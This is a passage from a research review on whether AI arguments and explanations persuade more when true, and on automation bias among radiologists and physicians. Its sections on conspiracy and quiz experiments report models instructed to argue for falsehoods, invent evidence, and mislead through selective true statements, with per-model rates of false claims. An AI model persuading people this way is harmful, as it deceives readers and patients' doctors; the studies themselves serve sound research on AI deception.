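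The test was whether the grandmasters could do something afterwards that they couldn't do before, not whether an explanation sounded right to them. The feeling of understanding that Trout describes isn't enough to pass such a test. But only four players took part, and people who practise puzzles tend to improve at them anyway. The concepts and the positions also both came from AlphaZero, so the improvement shows only that people can learn the concepts. The reason to think the concepts are sound is still that AlphaZero wins.

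Medicine could use the same method. If the AI keeps citing a texture inside nodules that no textbook describes, a hospital could teach radiologists to recognize it on old scans, then test them on new scans with known biopsy results. If they did better than equally experienced colleagues who had spent the same time on ordinary cases, they could look for the texture themselves, even on scans where the AI had not mentioned it.

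## Whether AI arguments persuade more when they are true

A reader who can't check every claim in an explanation has to rely partly on whether it convinces her. Her reaction is evidence of whether the AI is right only if AI arguments have a truth advantage, meaning they persuade more often when the position they argue for is true.

Researchers have tested whether AI arguments persuade members of the public more when they are true. Some found that true arguments were no more persuasive than false ones, others found that they were modestly more persuasive, and one experiment found that false explanations persuaded people more than honest ones.

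### How far AI arguments move people

AI systems now change strangers' minds more effectively than trained persuaders do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI or a human persuader. AI moved their ratings about 14 points more than a non-political chat did. The equivalent figure was 8.3 points for debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, even though they had paid research time and cash bonuses.

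In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

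Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That would be little help to a patient, since a doctor decides on a biopsy within days.

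Earlier experiments had already suggested that AI arguments persuade more when they contain more claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. They told the models to use one of several persuasion strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

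Accuracy fell as persuasion improved. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

One part of the 2025 experiments tested choosing the best of several drafts in practice. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 candidate replies and the reward model picked one. With open-source models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. With commercial models, it added only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were similar and left the reward model less to choose from. Selection therefore had a much smaller effect than it would have if the drafts were independent.

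*How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, warns against concluding from this that lies persuade better than facts. It suggests that a model trying to make many claims eventually runs out of reliable facts and starts to use weaker ones. The experiments support the warning. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its inaccurate claims became slightly more common, but it was no more persuasive.

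These results show that people respond to the number of facts offered and rarely notice which are wrong. They don't directly measure whether people are easier to persuade of true conclusions, because the conclusions were policy proposals, which are neither true nor false.

### The same system arguing both ways

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. This was encouraging because it suggested that people give up false beliefs when someone patiently shows them the evidence. But an AI might be just as good at persuading people to believe something false.

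In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans, over four studies, to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first study, people rated their belief at 55 out of 100 on average. An AI then argued for or against the theory. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

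| Model | Change in belief after arguing for the theory | Change in belief after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
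| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two rows, the difference between the two directions is not statistically significant. People who heard the case for the theory also rated the AI's arguments as stronger and said they had learned more new information. Arguments for a false theory may seem more novel because an AI that can invent evidence can always offer something the listener hasn't heard.

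Very large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued for the truth, a difference that the averages don't show. In the first study, 16% of people who heard the case against the theory moved at least 40 points towards the AI's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. A change that large therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, which would raise the radiologist's probability from 30% to 49%. Costello and colleagues noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, but it appeared again in their fourth study.

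The third row is the most informative because only the instructions differed. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut its power to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds but hardly changed its power to debunk them. In 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, it did not, and people came away believing the theory less. When it did promote the theory, it still had only 64% of the standard model's effect.

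But it still persuaded some people of false theories using mostly true statements. In the quarter of conversations where the standard model's claims were most accurate, it raised belief by 11.5 points. Checking the individual claims would not have protected these people, because the AI misled them through what it chose to mention.

Unlike the other newer models, GPT-5.2 rarely promoted the theory when told to. It tried in only 21% of conversations, even though it had explicit permission to invent evidence. It argued against the theory in most of the rest, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. The developer's training therefore has a large effect on whether a model follows such instructions.

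Participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. The proportion who wanted to share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it. Hearing the case for it had little effect on what they would share. People may be more careful about what they put their names to than about what they privately find plausible. Radiologists sign their reports, so they might be more careful too, but the study didn't test that.

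### Questions with right answers

Conspiracy theories are an unusual subject, and people choose them partly for reasons unrelated to evidence. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used two-answer questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball.

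Each person answered 30 questions and said how confident they were. They got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer and allowed to make things up. In the last conversation, it always argued against the person's own answer.

In the first experiment, the AI persuaded people in 76% of final conversations when it argued for the truth and in 82% when it argued for a falsehood. The difference was not significant. But the final conversation was always about a question that the person had been very unsure about.

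The results changed when people started out confident. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the AI disagreed with someone who could not tell from its record whether it was right. The last two rows of the table are estimates from a statistical model fitted to these conversations.

| Conversations with an AI adviser | Won over when the AI argued for the truth | Won over when it argued for a falsehood | Likelihood ratio of being won over |
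|---|---|---|---|
| First conversation | 82% | 60% | 1.37 |
| Last conversation | 81% | 78% | 1.04 |
| Estimate for people 50% confident | 83% | 82% | 1.01 |
| Estimate for people 90% confident | 77% | 60% | 1.28 |

Most of the gap between the top two rows arises because first conversations were always about questions people felt sure about, while many last conversations were about questions they did not feel sure about.

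Nearly all of the advantage of true arguments came from people who were confident and right. They became much harder to argue out of their answer as their confidence rose, presumably because they knew enough to see what was wrong with the AI's case. People who were confident and wrong stayed fairly easy to correct. But people couldn't reliably tell which group they were in, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

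Suppose the radiologist resembles the people in the last row. If the AI's explanation convinces her, the ratio is 1.28 and her 30% should rise to 35%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 23% divided by 40%, or 0.58, and her 30% should fall to 20%. She learns more from remaining unconvinced than from being convinced, as she did when the AI had tried several drafts and failed to satisfy her.

The arguments themselves seem to have helped people tell truth from falsehood, at least on questions they felt sure about. In the third experiment, some people saw only a message stating the AI's recommended answer. On the first four questions, among people who never learned whether their answers were right, this message moved 25% towards true answers and 32% towards false ones. A conversation moved 81% towards true answers and 48% towards false ones. Conversation therefore increased acceptance of true answers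 much more than acceptance of false ones.

This gives some support to judging an argument on its merits. But it comes from an exploratory analysis, and the difference did not show up reliably in people's first conversation in that experiment.

### Learning whom to trust

Jones and colleagues also had some advisers give the right answer in all of the first four conversations, some in half of them and some in none. They then measured how many people adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth. Some groups saw the correct answer after each conversation, while others never did.

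| Last question | Correct answers shown | Adviser always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the person was least sure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the person was least sure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the person was most sure about, and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| One the person was most sure about, and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |

People who saw the correct answers relied more on the good adviser than on the bad one, while people who didn't see them treated all the advisers much the same. In the last row, the always-wrong adviser did a little better (48% against 38%), but chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

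In the third row's experiment, the AI's final answer was always wrong. Of the people who had learned that the AI was right four times in a row, 67% let it talk them out of a correct answer they had been sure about, compared with 38% of those who never learned that it had been right. Feedback correctly taught people that the AI was usually reliable, but it also made them more likely to accept its wrong answer. The Go commentators had the same difficulty with AlphaGo, because they could not tell from its record which of its moves were bad.

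The bad adviser also persuaded 61% of people on questions they felt unsure about, even after it had made four errors in a row. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but many followed it anyway.

Surprisingly, people without feedback learned nothing about the adviser's reliability. On the early questions they were less likely to accept false answers than true ones, but after resisting the adviser several times, they trusted it as much as ever on the next question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Similarly, a radiologist who overrules an AI ten times and never hears what happened to the patients might trust its eleventh explanation as much as its first.

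Trust in AI also seems to start high. In a fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of people in the first conversation where it disagreed with them, while human advisers persuaded 50%. After that, the AI had more trust to lose than to gain, although one comparison suggested that a good record still helped it a little.

### Explanations attached to a verdict

The AI in these experiments argued back, but more often an AI gives a verdict with a few sentences of reasons. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) studied that situation with 1,192 people and 20 observations per person. An AI classified information as true or false, sometimes with an explanation. Its false verdicts were more persuasive with an explanation than without one, and its deceptive explanations were more persuasive than its honest ones.

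Part of this may be because most people already lean towards the truth, which leaves an honest explanation little room to change their minds and a deceptive one plenty. In that case, the deceptive explanations could still be harmful, but they would not necessarily be better arguments.

The deceptive explanations in that experiment were meant to mislead, whereas an AI that makes an ordinary error is explaining the answer it actually gave. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing ordinary errors. GPT-4o predicted, from a short list of facts, whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned above a certain income, and it was right roughly 70% of the time. It also justified each prediction in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Then 320 people made the same predictions,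 with one style of explanation or with none, and learned after each one whether they had been right.

People followed the AI more often when it gave reasons, though the increase was clearly significant only for the neutral explanations. The extreme explanations seem to have put some readers off, and readers spent longer on them. Accuracy did not change. Marusich and colleagues looked at the right and wrong predictions separately and found that much of the extra reliance was on the wrong predictions.

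Explanations can change how much people rely on an AI without measurably changing their accuracy. If explanations raise reliance by five percentage points on right and wrong predictions alike, and the AI is right 70% of the time, accuracy rises by two points (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5), which a study of this size would probably miss. But when the AI disagrees with the radiologist, it is right only 30% of the time, so the same increase in reliance would lower her accuracy in those cases by two points. An explanation that only makes people agree with the AI more often therefore helps only when the AI is usually right.

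Nearly a third of the people who saw only the prediction or a neutral explanation did better than the AI, compared with fewer than a quarter of those in the two persuasive groups. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that persuasive writing discourages people from using what they know.

### Why the results differ

What people already knew explains much of the disagreement between these studies. Costello and colleagues deliberately chose theories that people were unsure about, and found that true arguments were on average no more persuasive than false ones. Jones and colleagues also found no advantage for true arguments when people were unsure, but they did find one when people felt confident. A reader who knows nothing about a subject has nothing to check a claim against, so a false claim looks the same to her as a true one.

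It also matters whether the AI is free to invent evidence, although the studies seem to conflict on this. Telling GPT-4o to be truthful made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, while telling another model to fabricate made it no better at political persuasion. The second test was weak, since the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The topics may also explain the difference. There are respectable facts on both sides of most policy questions, so a model gains little by making more up. There are few good facts in favour of chemtrails, so a model that has to be truthful has little to use. If so, inventing evidence helps most when the conclusion is false and there is little true evidence for it. A false claim that a nodule is cancerous probably falls somewhere in between, since a harmless nodule often has a few real features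 that suggest cancer.

Some of the measured truth advantage may come from models failing to keep defending false positions. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the AI abandoned its position in 8% of the conversations where it had to defend a falsehood, but in only one of 1,467 where it had to defend the truth. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half its day-ten size. The answer is day nine. Told to argue for day five, the AI gave up 54% of the time. Without the conversations in which it gave up, its overall truth advantage is no longer quite statistically significant. Excluding them may overcorrect, since the AI may have given in to the people who were hardest to fool. But GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, so newer models may be less likely to reveal a falsehood by abandoning it.

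A mistaken AI usually gives reasons for the answer it reached, and nobody has told it to defend something it could recognize as wrong. In the fourth experiment, human advisers who had to argue against their own answer persuaded people 74% of the time when the assigned answer was true and 26% when it was false, a ratio of 2.8. Advisers who argued for their own answer against someone who disagreed succeeded 56% of the time when they were right and 43% when they were wrong, a ratio of 1.3, and that difference could have been chance. People apparently defend a false claim much better when they believe it.

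Experiments that order a model to lie may make its errors look easier to spot than they would be in a clinic, where an AI that disagrees with a radiologist is arguing for its own answer. Jones and colleagues raise a related doubt about the AI results. In their experiments, the true answer was also mostly the one the model would have given if asked directly, so an advantage for the truth would look the same as an advantage for the model's own answer. If the advantage is for the model's own answer, it would also make the model more persuasive when it is wrong.

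### What the public can't show about experts

None of these experiments asked specialists to judge arguments in their own field. Most of Jones and colleagues' participants were undergraduates with no financial stake in their answers, and Costello and colleagues' were Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. Experts may do better because they know more, and there is some evidence for this. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was a little smaller among people who knew more about the issue, and more educated people were slightly harder for an AI to persuade about conspiracy theories.

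Other results are less reassuring. Jones and colleagues asked people to rate their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. Those who rated themselves higher were more confident and more often right, but no better at resisting the AI. People who liked effortful thinking were somewhat better at resisting it. However, only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", and a student who rates herself advanced in physics has far less expertise than someone who has read scans for twenty years.

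Two differences should make the radiologist harder to mislead than the people discussing billiard balls. She can look at the scan, while they had agreed not to look anything up. She will also probably read a paragraph instead of arguing for five minutes, and the 2025 political experiments found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. But a conversation also gave people their best chance to find the flaws in a false argument, and she wouldn't have that chance if she only read a paragraph.

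Her confidence is harder to interpret. She disagrees with the AI on a subject she knows well, as did the people for whom the truth advantage was largest. But that advantage depended on confident people knowing something that exposed the false argument. When an AI reaches a conclusion that a whole field rejects, the field may lack the facts that would settle the question. She would then be as sure of herself as the students who got the billiard ball right, with no more relevant knowledge than the students who guessed. Trials with physicians can show how often an expert accepts a wrong diagnosis that comes with good reasons, but only for cases where somebody else already knows the answer.

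## Whether expertise protects against a wrong but convincing explanation

Medicine is the best field for testing whether experts resist bad explanations better than the public does, because it has both specialists and cases with confirmed diagnoses. Researchers can show a doctor an AI's diagnosis of one of these cases and see whether she accepts it.

The most useful trials measure both how often doctors follow correct AI advice and how often they reject wrong advice. Average accuracy can rise even when doctors reject wrong advice less often, because the AI is usually right and following it helps more often than it hurts.

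In these trials, experience partly protected doctors against wrong advice. Doctors followed correct advice more often when it came with written steps or with citations that seemed to support it. But the steps did not make them better at rejecting wrong advice, and most doctors who thought a citation supported a wrong answer abandoned a correct one.

### Experienced readers and wrong verdicts

The best-known test of experience, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), involved no explanations. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, while an AI system appeared to suggest a category for each one. The system was simulated, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis. Its first ten suggestions were all right, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the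 next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still misread more than half of the mammograms.

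Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than deployed systems make, and that these readings had no consequences for patients. So the experiment shows that even very experienced radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

Other studies also find that training helps. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave written breast-imaging cases to 20 residents at two levels of training and found that more training was strongly protective, with an odds ratio of 0.09. Its researchers want larger studies to confirm the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a medical education paper, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when the output is harder to check.

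Knowing about AI is a different kind of expertise. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint, set out to test whether physicians trained in AI are vulnerable to its errors when they can choose whether to use it. According to Sánchez's description of the published trial, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The researchers gave half of them suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of six cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained physicians for comparison.

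Doctors may respond to an AI's errors much as they do to a colleague's. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was credited to an AI or a human expert.

An AI can also mislead experts by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez also describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in the British health service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them.

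### Showing doctors where the AI looked

If doctors follow an AI's wrong verdicts, one remedy is to show them its reasoning. Dratsch proposed something similar in 2023, according to the Radiological Society of North America. He suggested showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions.

A larger trial had already tested one version of this, although its results came out later that year. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital clinicians, including physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. They first worked without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They then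 saw predictions from an ordinary model and from one the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw a visual explanation of each prediction.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, no explanation | Change in accuracy, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a worthwhile benefit is still possible.

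According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The radiologist would probably notice the equivalent in her own work, such as a heat map that lights up the technician's marker in the corner of the scan. Many of Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians did not notice the problem or did not see why it mattered, though most of them were presumably less used to reading images than a radiologist is.

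Specialists don't seem to gain much from visual explanations either. The literature review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a visual explanation. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

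Written explanations might work better than showing only where the AI looked, because they can also describe what it found. But they can be more persuasive. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's written explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses shown to them, even though the explanations contained nontrivial errors.

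### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of written explanations on 101 American radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 published cases from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and typed the diagnosis instead of choosing it from a list.

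The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's output, including its errors, each in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no justification, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis.

Radiologists given step-by-step explanations were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group given a bare answer. The bare answer and the list of five improved accuracy over no AI by 5.0 and 2.5 points, but neither improvement was statistically significant.

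This is the strongest result in favour of giving experts reasons. Spitzer and colleagues think the steps helped radiologists judge when GPT-4 was right, but their figures on how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's do not clearly show this.

| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis right, its reasons right | Diagnosis right, reasons wrong | Diagnosis wrong, reasons right | Diagnosis wrong, reasons wrong |
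|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five (first item) | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 90.8% | 94.0% | – | 30.4% |

When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time, whether they had seen the steps behind it or only the answer. If seeing the steps had helped them spot errors, that figure should have been lower for those who saw them.

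Radiologists who read the steps also accepted right diagnoses as readily when the reasoning was wrong (94.0%) as when it was right (90.8%). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the correctness of the explanation had a limited effect on whether radiologists followed the advice. Bad reasoning should have made anyone judging the arguments strictly on their merits less likely to accept the diagnosis, but many of these radiologists may have recognized the disease themselves.

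The table cannot show how many radiologists changed their minds, because nobody recorded what they thought before they saw the AI's output. Some of the 30% would have made the same mistake alone. The 30.4% also comes from 23 radiologists looking at the same four patients, because GPT-4's step-by-step diagnosis was wrong in only four of the 20 cases.

#### Where the gain came from

Part of the 7.2-point gain may have come from better answers rather than better explanations. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses, increasing the number of cases it got right from 15 to 16.

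Suppose 90% of radiologists get a case right when GPT-4 does. When GPT-4 is wrong, about 30% repeat its mistake, so between 0% and 70% get the case right. If GPT-4 got one more of 20 cases right, the radiologists' average accuracy would rise by roughly 1 to 4.5 points.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways, with conflicting results. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and reasons were right, the step-by-step group still did better than the bare-answer group. They then kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and reasons were right in every format or wrong in every format. On these cases, accuracy was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with a bare answer, 94.0% with the steps and 95.8% with the list, and the steps no longer had a significant effect.

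Spitzer and colleagues note that the matched comparison leaves out the cases in which the AI's help made the most difference. It also has fewer cases, which makes any effect harder to detect. But it is the fairest test of the explanations themselves, because it compares radiologists who received equally good answers. The trial is therefore good evidence that asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning produced more useful output, but weak evidence that reading the reasoning helped radiologists judge that output.

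#### The list of five

The list was most harmful when its first diagnosis was wrong. Radiologists gave that diagnosis 63% of the time when its justification was correct and 80% of the time when the justification was incorrect.

This is surprising because doctors are taught to compare several possible diagnoses. It also goes against Fok and Weld's conjecture about the maze with three exits, since the list gave radiologists something like a path to each exit. The right diagnosis was second on the list in three of the seven cases where the first was wrong.

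Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop considering others. They cite earlier research by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein on how people judge whether a branching diagram of possible causes has left anything out. The short justifications may also have given too little detail to compare. A list that gave the evidence for and against each diagnosis might work better, but this trial didn't test one.

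The radiologists rated the AI's help about equally useful in all three formats, even though one format led most of its readers to adopt GPT-4's errors. This fits Trout's warning that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to how well someone understands.

#### Specialists in their own field

Spitzer and colleagues also looked at specialists reading cases from their own subspecialty, such as neuroradiologists reading brain scans. Compared with similar specialists without AI, their accuracy was 13.0 points higher with the steps, 7.9 points higher with a bare answer and 3.7 points higher with the list. Only the gain with the steps was clearly significant. Radiologists with more years of practice showed much the same pattern as those with fewer.

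So specialists still gained from the AI's reasons on the cases they knew best. But these gains in accuracy don't show whether specialists were better than generalists at rejecting wrong diagnoses. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, including those who had read its reasons.

### Citations that seem to support the answer

Many AI systems now cite sources, which gives experts something to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how 46 physicians working in dermatology used such citations. Twenty had at least ten years of experience after residency.

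Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions from a pool of 320. For each question, they chose an answer alone, then saw the AI's choice and the passages it had cited from clinical guidelines and a textbook. They rated each passage on the question, "Does this cited text contain enough information that supports the LLM's answer?" and then kept or changed their answer. The citations were the only reasons the AI gave, since it didn't write an argument. Chanda and colleagues used Llama-4 Scout, a model that a clinic could run on its own computers.

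Unlike Spitzer and colleagues, the researchers recorded each physician's answer before showing the AI's, so they could measure how often physicians were right to rely on the AI and how often they were right to rely on themselves. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with physicians correcting 110 wrong answers and abandoning 23 right ones. Physicians adopted the AI's answer in 64.3% of cases where they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own in 64.6% of cases where they were right and it was wrong.

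Within those averages, the results differed greatly depending on whether physicians thought at least one citation supported the AI's answer.

| The physician's view of the citations | Adopted the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
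| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |

When physicians thought a citation supported the AI's wrong answer, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that settles the question, and that physicians didn't reliably notice when that evidence was missing. Such a citation may be worse than none, because it makes a wrong answer look already verified.

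#### What perceived support is worth

The calculation below uses these published counts to work out how strongly a physician's impression of support should count as evidence. Chanda and colleagues do not report this result.

There were 219 decisions in which either the physician or the AI was right and the other was wrong. The AI was right in 171 of them, or 78%. Physicians saw support in 121 of those 171 decisions, and in 23 of the 48 in which the AI was wrong. The likelihood ratio of perceived support is therefore

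(121 / 171) / (23 / 48) = 0.71 / 0.48 ≈ 1.5

When a trained physician judged that the evidence supported the AI's answer, the chance that the answer was right rose from 78% to 84%. When the physician judged that it didn't, the chance fell to 67%. If the same likelihood ratios held for the radiologist, who starts at 30%, she would move to 39% if the evidence seemed to support the AI and to 19% if it didn't. The physicians' judgement of support was therefore weak evidence that the AI was right.

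The ratio is uncertain, mainly because the AI was wrong in so few of these decisions. If physicians had rated the citations differently in four of the 48, the ratio could have been 1.3 or 1.8. Treating all the decisions as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 2.0. The true interval is probably wider, because three physicians answered each of 192 questions and one misleading passage could have counted up to three times.

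Chanda and colleagues also did not randomize which answers came with supportive citations. The physicians rated the passages after they had seen the AI's answer. A physician who already doubted her own answer might have read a passage more generously, so she would have seen support because she was persuaded. Physicians were instructed to ignore whether they thought the answer was correct, but people can't always do that.

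The study also had no group that saw the AI's answer without citations, and none that simply thought about each question twice. Physicians abandoned 23 right answers, 17 of them on questions the AI got wrong. In the other six cases the AI had agreed with them, so those changes clearly had little to do with following the AI.

Chanda and colleagues say that physicians' judgement of the citations helped them when they saw no support but failed them when they did. This is true if the aim is to resist wrong advice. But when they saw no support, they declined the AI's answer 56 times, and the AI was right in 33 of those cases. When they saw support and accepted its answer, it was right in 93 of 108 cases. Physicians lost more right answers by distrusting advice they judged unsupported than by trusting advice that only looked supported, because the AI was usually right in both situations.

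#### Judging each case or following a rule

Overall, physicians adopted the AI's answer in 64% of the disagreements in which it was right and 35% of those in which it was wrong, so they were 1.8 times as likely to be convinced when it was right. At that ratio, being convinced would raise the radiologist's estimate of the chance that the AI is right from 30% to 44%. The ratio is higher than the 1.3 or so that Jones and colleagues' results imply for confident members of the public, though the two experiments are too different to compare closely.

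If physicians' rates of adopting right answers and resisting wrong ones stayed the same, they would settle about 64% of disagreements correctly, however often the AI was right. The table compares that with two simple rules that require no judgement.

| Times the AI is right in 100 disagreements | Right answers if she always sides with the AI | If she always keeps her own answer | If she judges as well as Chanda and colleagues' physicians |
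|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 70 | 65 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 64 |
| 78 | 78 | 22 | 64 |

Judging each disagreement individually gives an expert the best result only when the AI is right in roughly 36% to 64% of them. Outside that range, the expert's impressions of individual cases are too weak to improve on always siding with whichever of the two is more reliable. In Chanda and colleagues' trial, physicians were right in 141 of the 219 disagreements, but would have been right in 171 if they had always sided with the AI.

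This supports the case for relying on the track record, since the radiologist needs one to know which row of the table applies to her. But the calculation assumes that the two rates stay the same when the AI's reliability changes. Physicians would probably become more suspicious of a system that was usually wrong, perhaps after only a few surprising errors.

It also counts every mistake as equally bad, but for the radiologist, missing a cancer is worse than ordering an unnecessary biopsy. She might therefore reasonably order one at a 44% or even a 30% chance of cancer. Her judgement of the explanation can affect that decision even when it doesn't change which diagnosis is more likely.

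### How hard the advice is to check

AI has helped doctors most when they could easily check its advice. Sánchez describes a trial in the Swedish breast-screening programme that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms. Readers detected cancer in 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI support, compared with 5.0 without it. In a task like this, the system points to a particular region and the reader can look at it.

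The results are different for open-ended diagnosis. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases using their usual resources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians who worked with an AI did better than those using conventional resources, but weren't clearly better than the AI alone.

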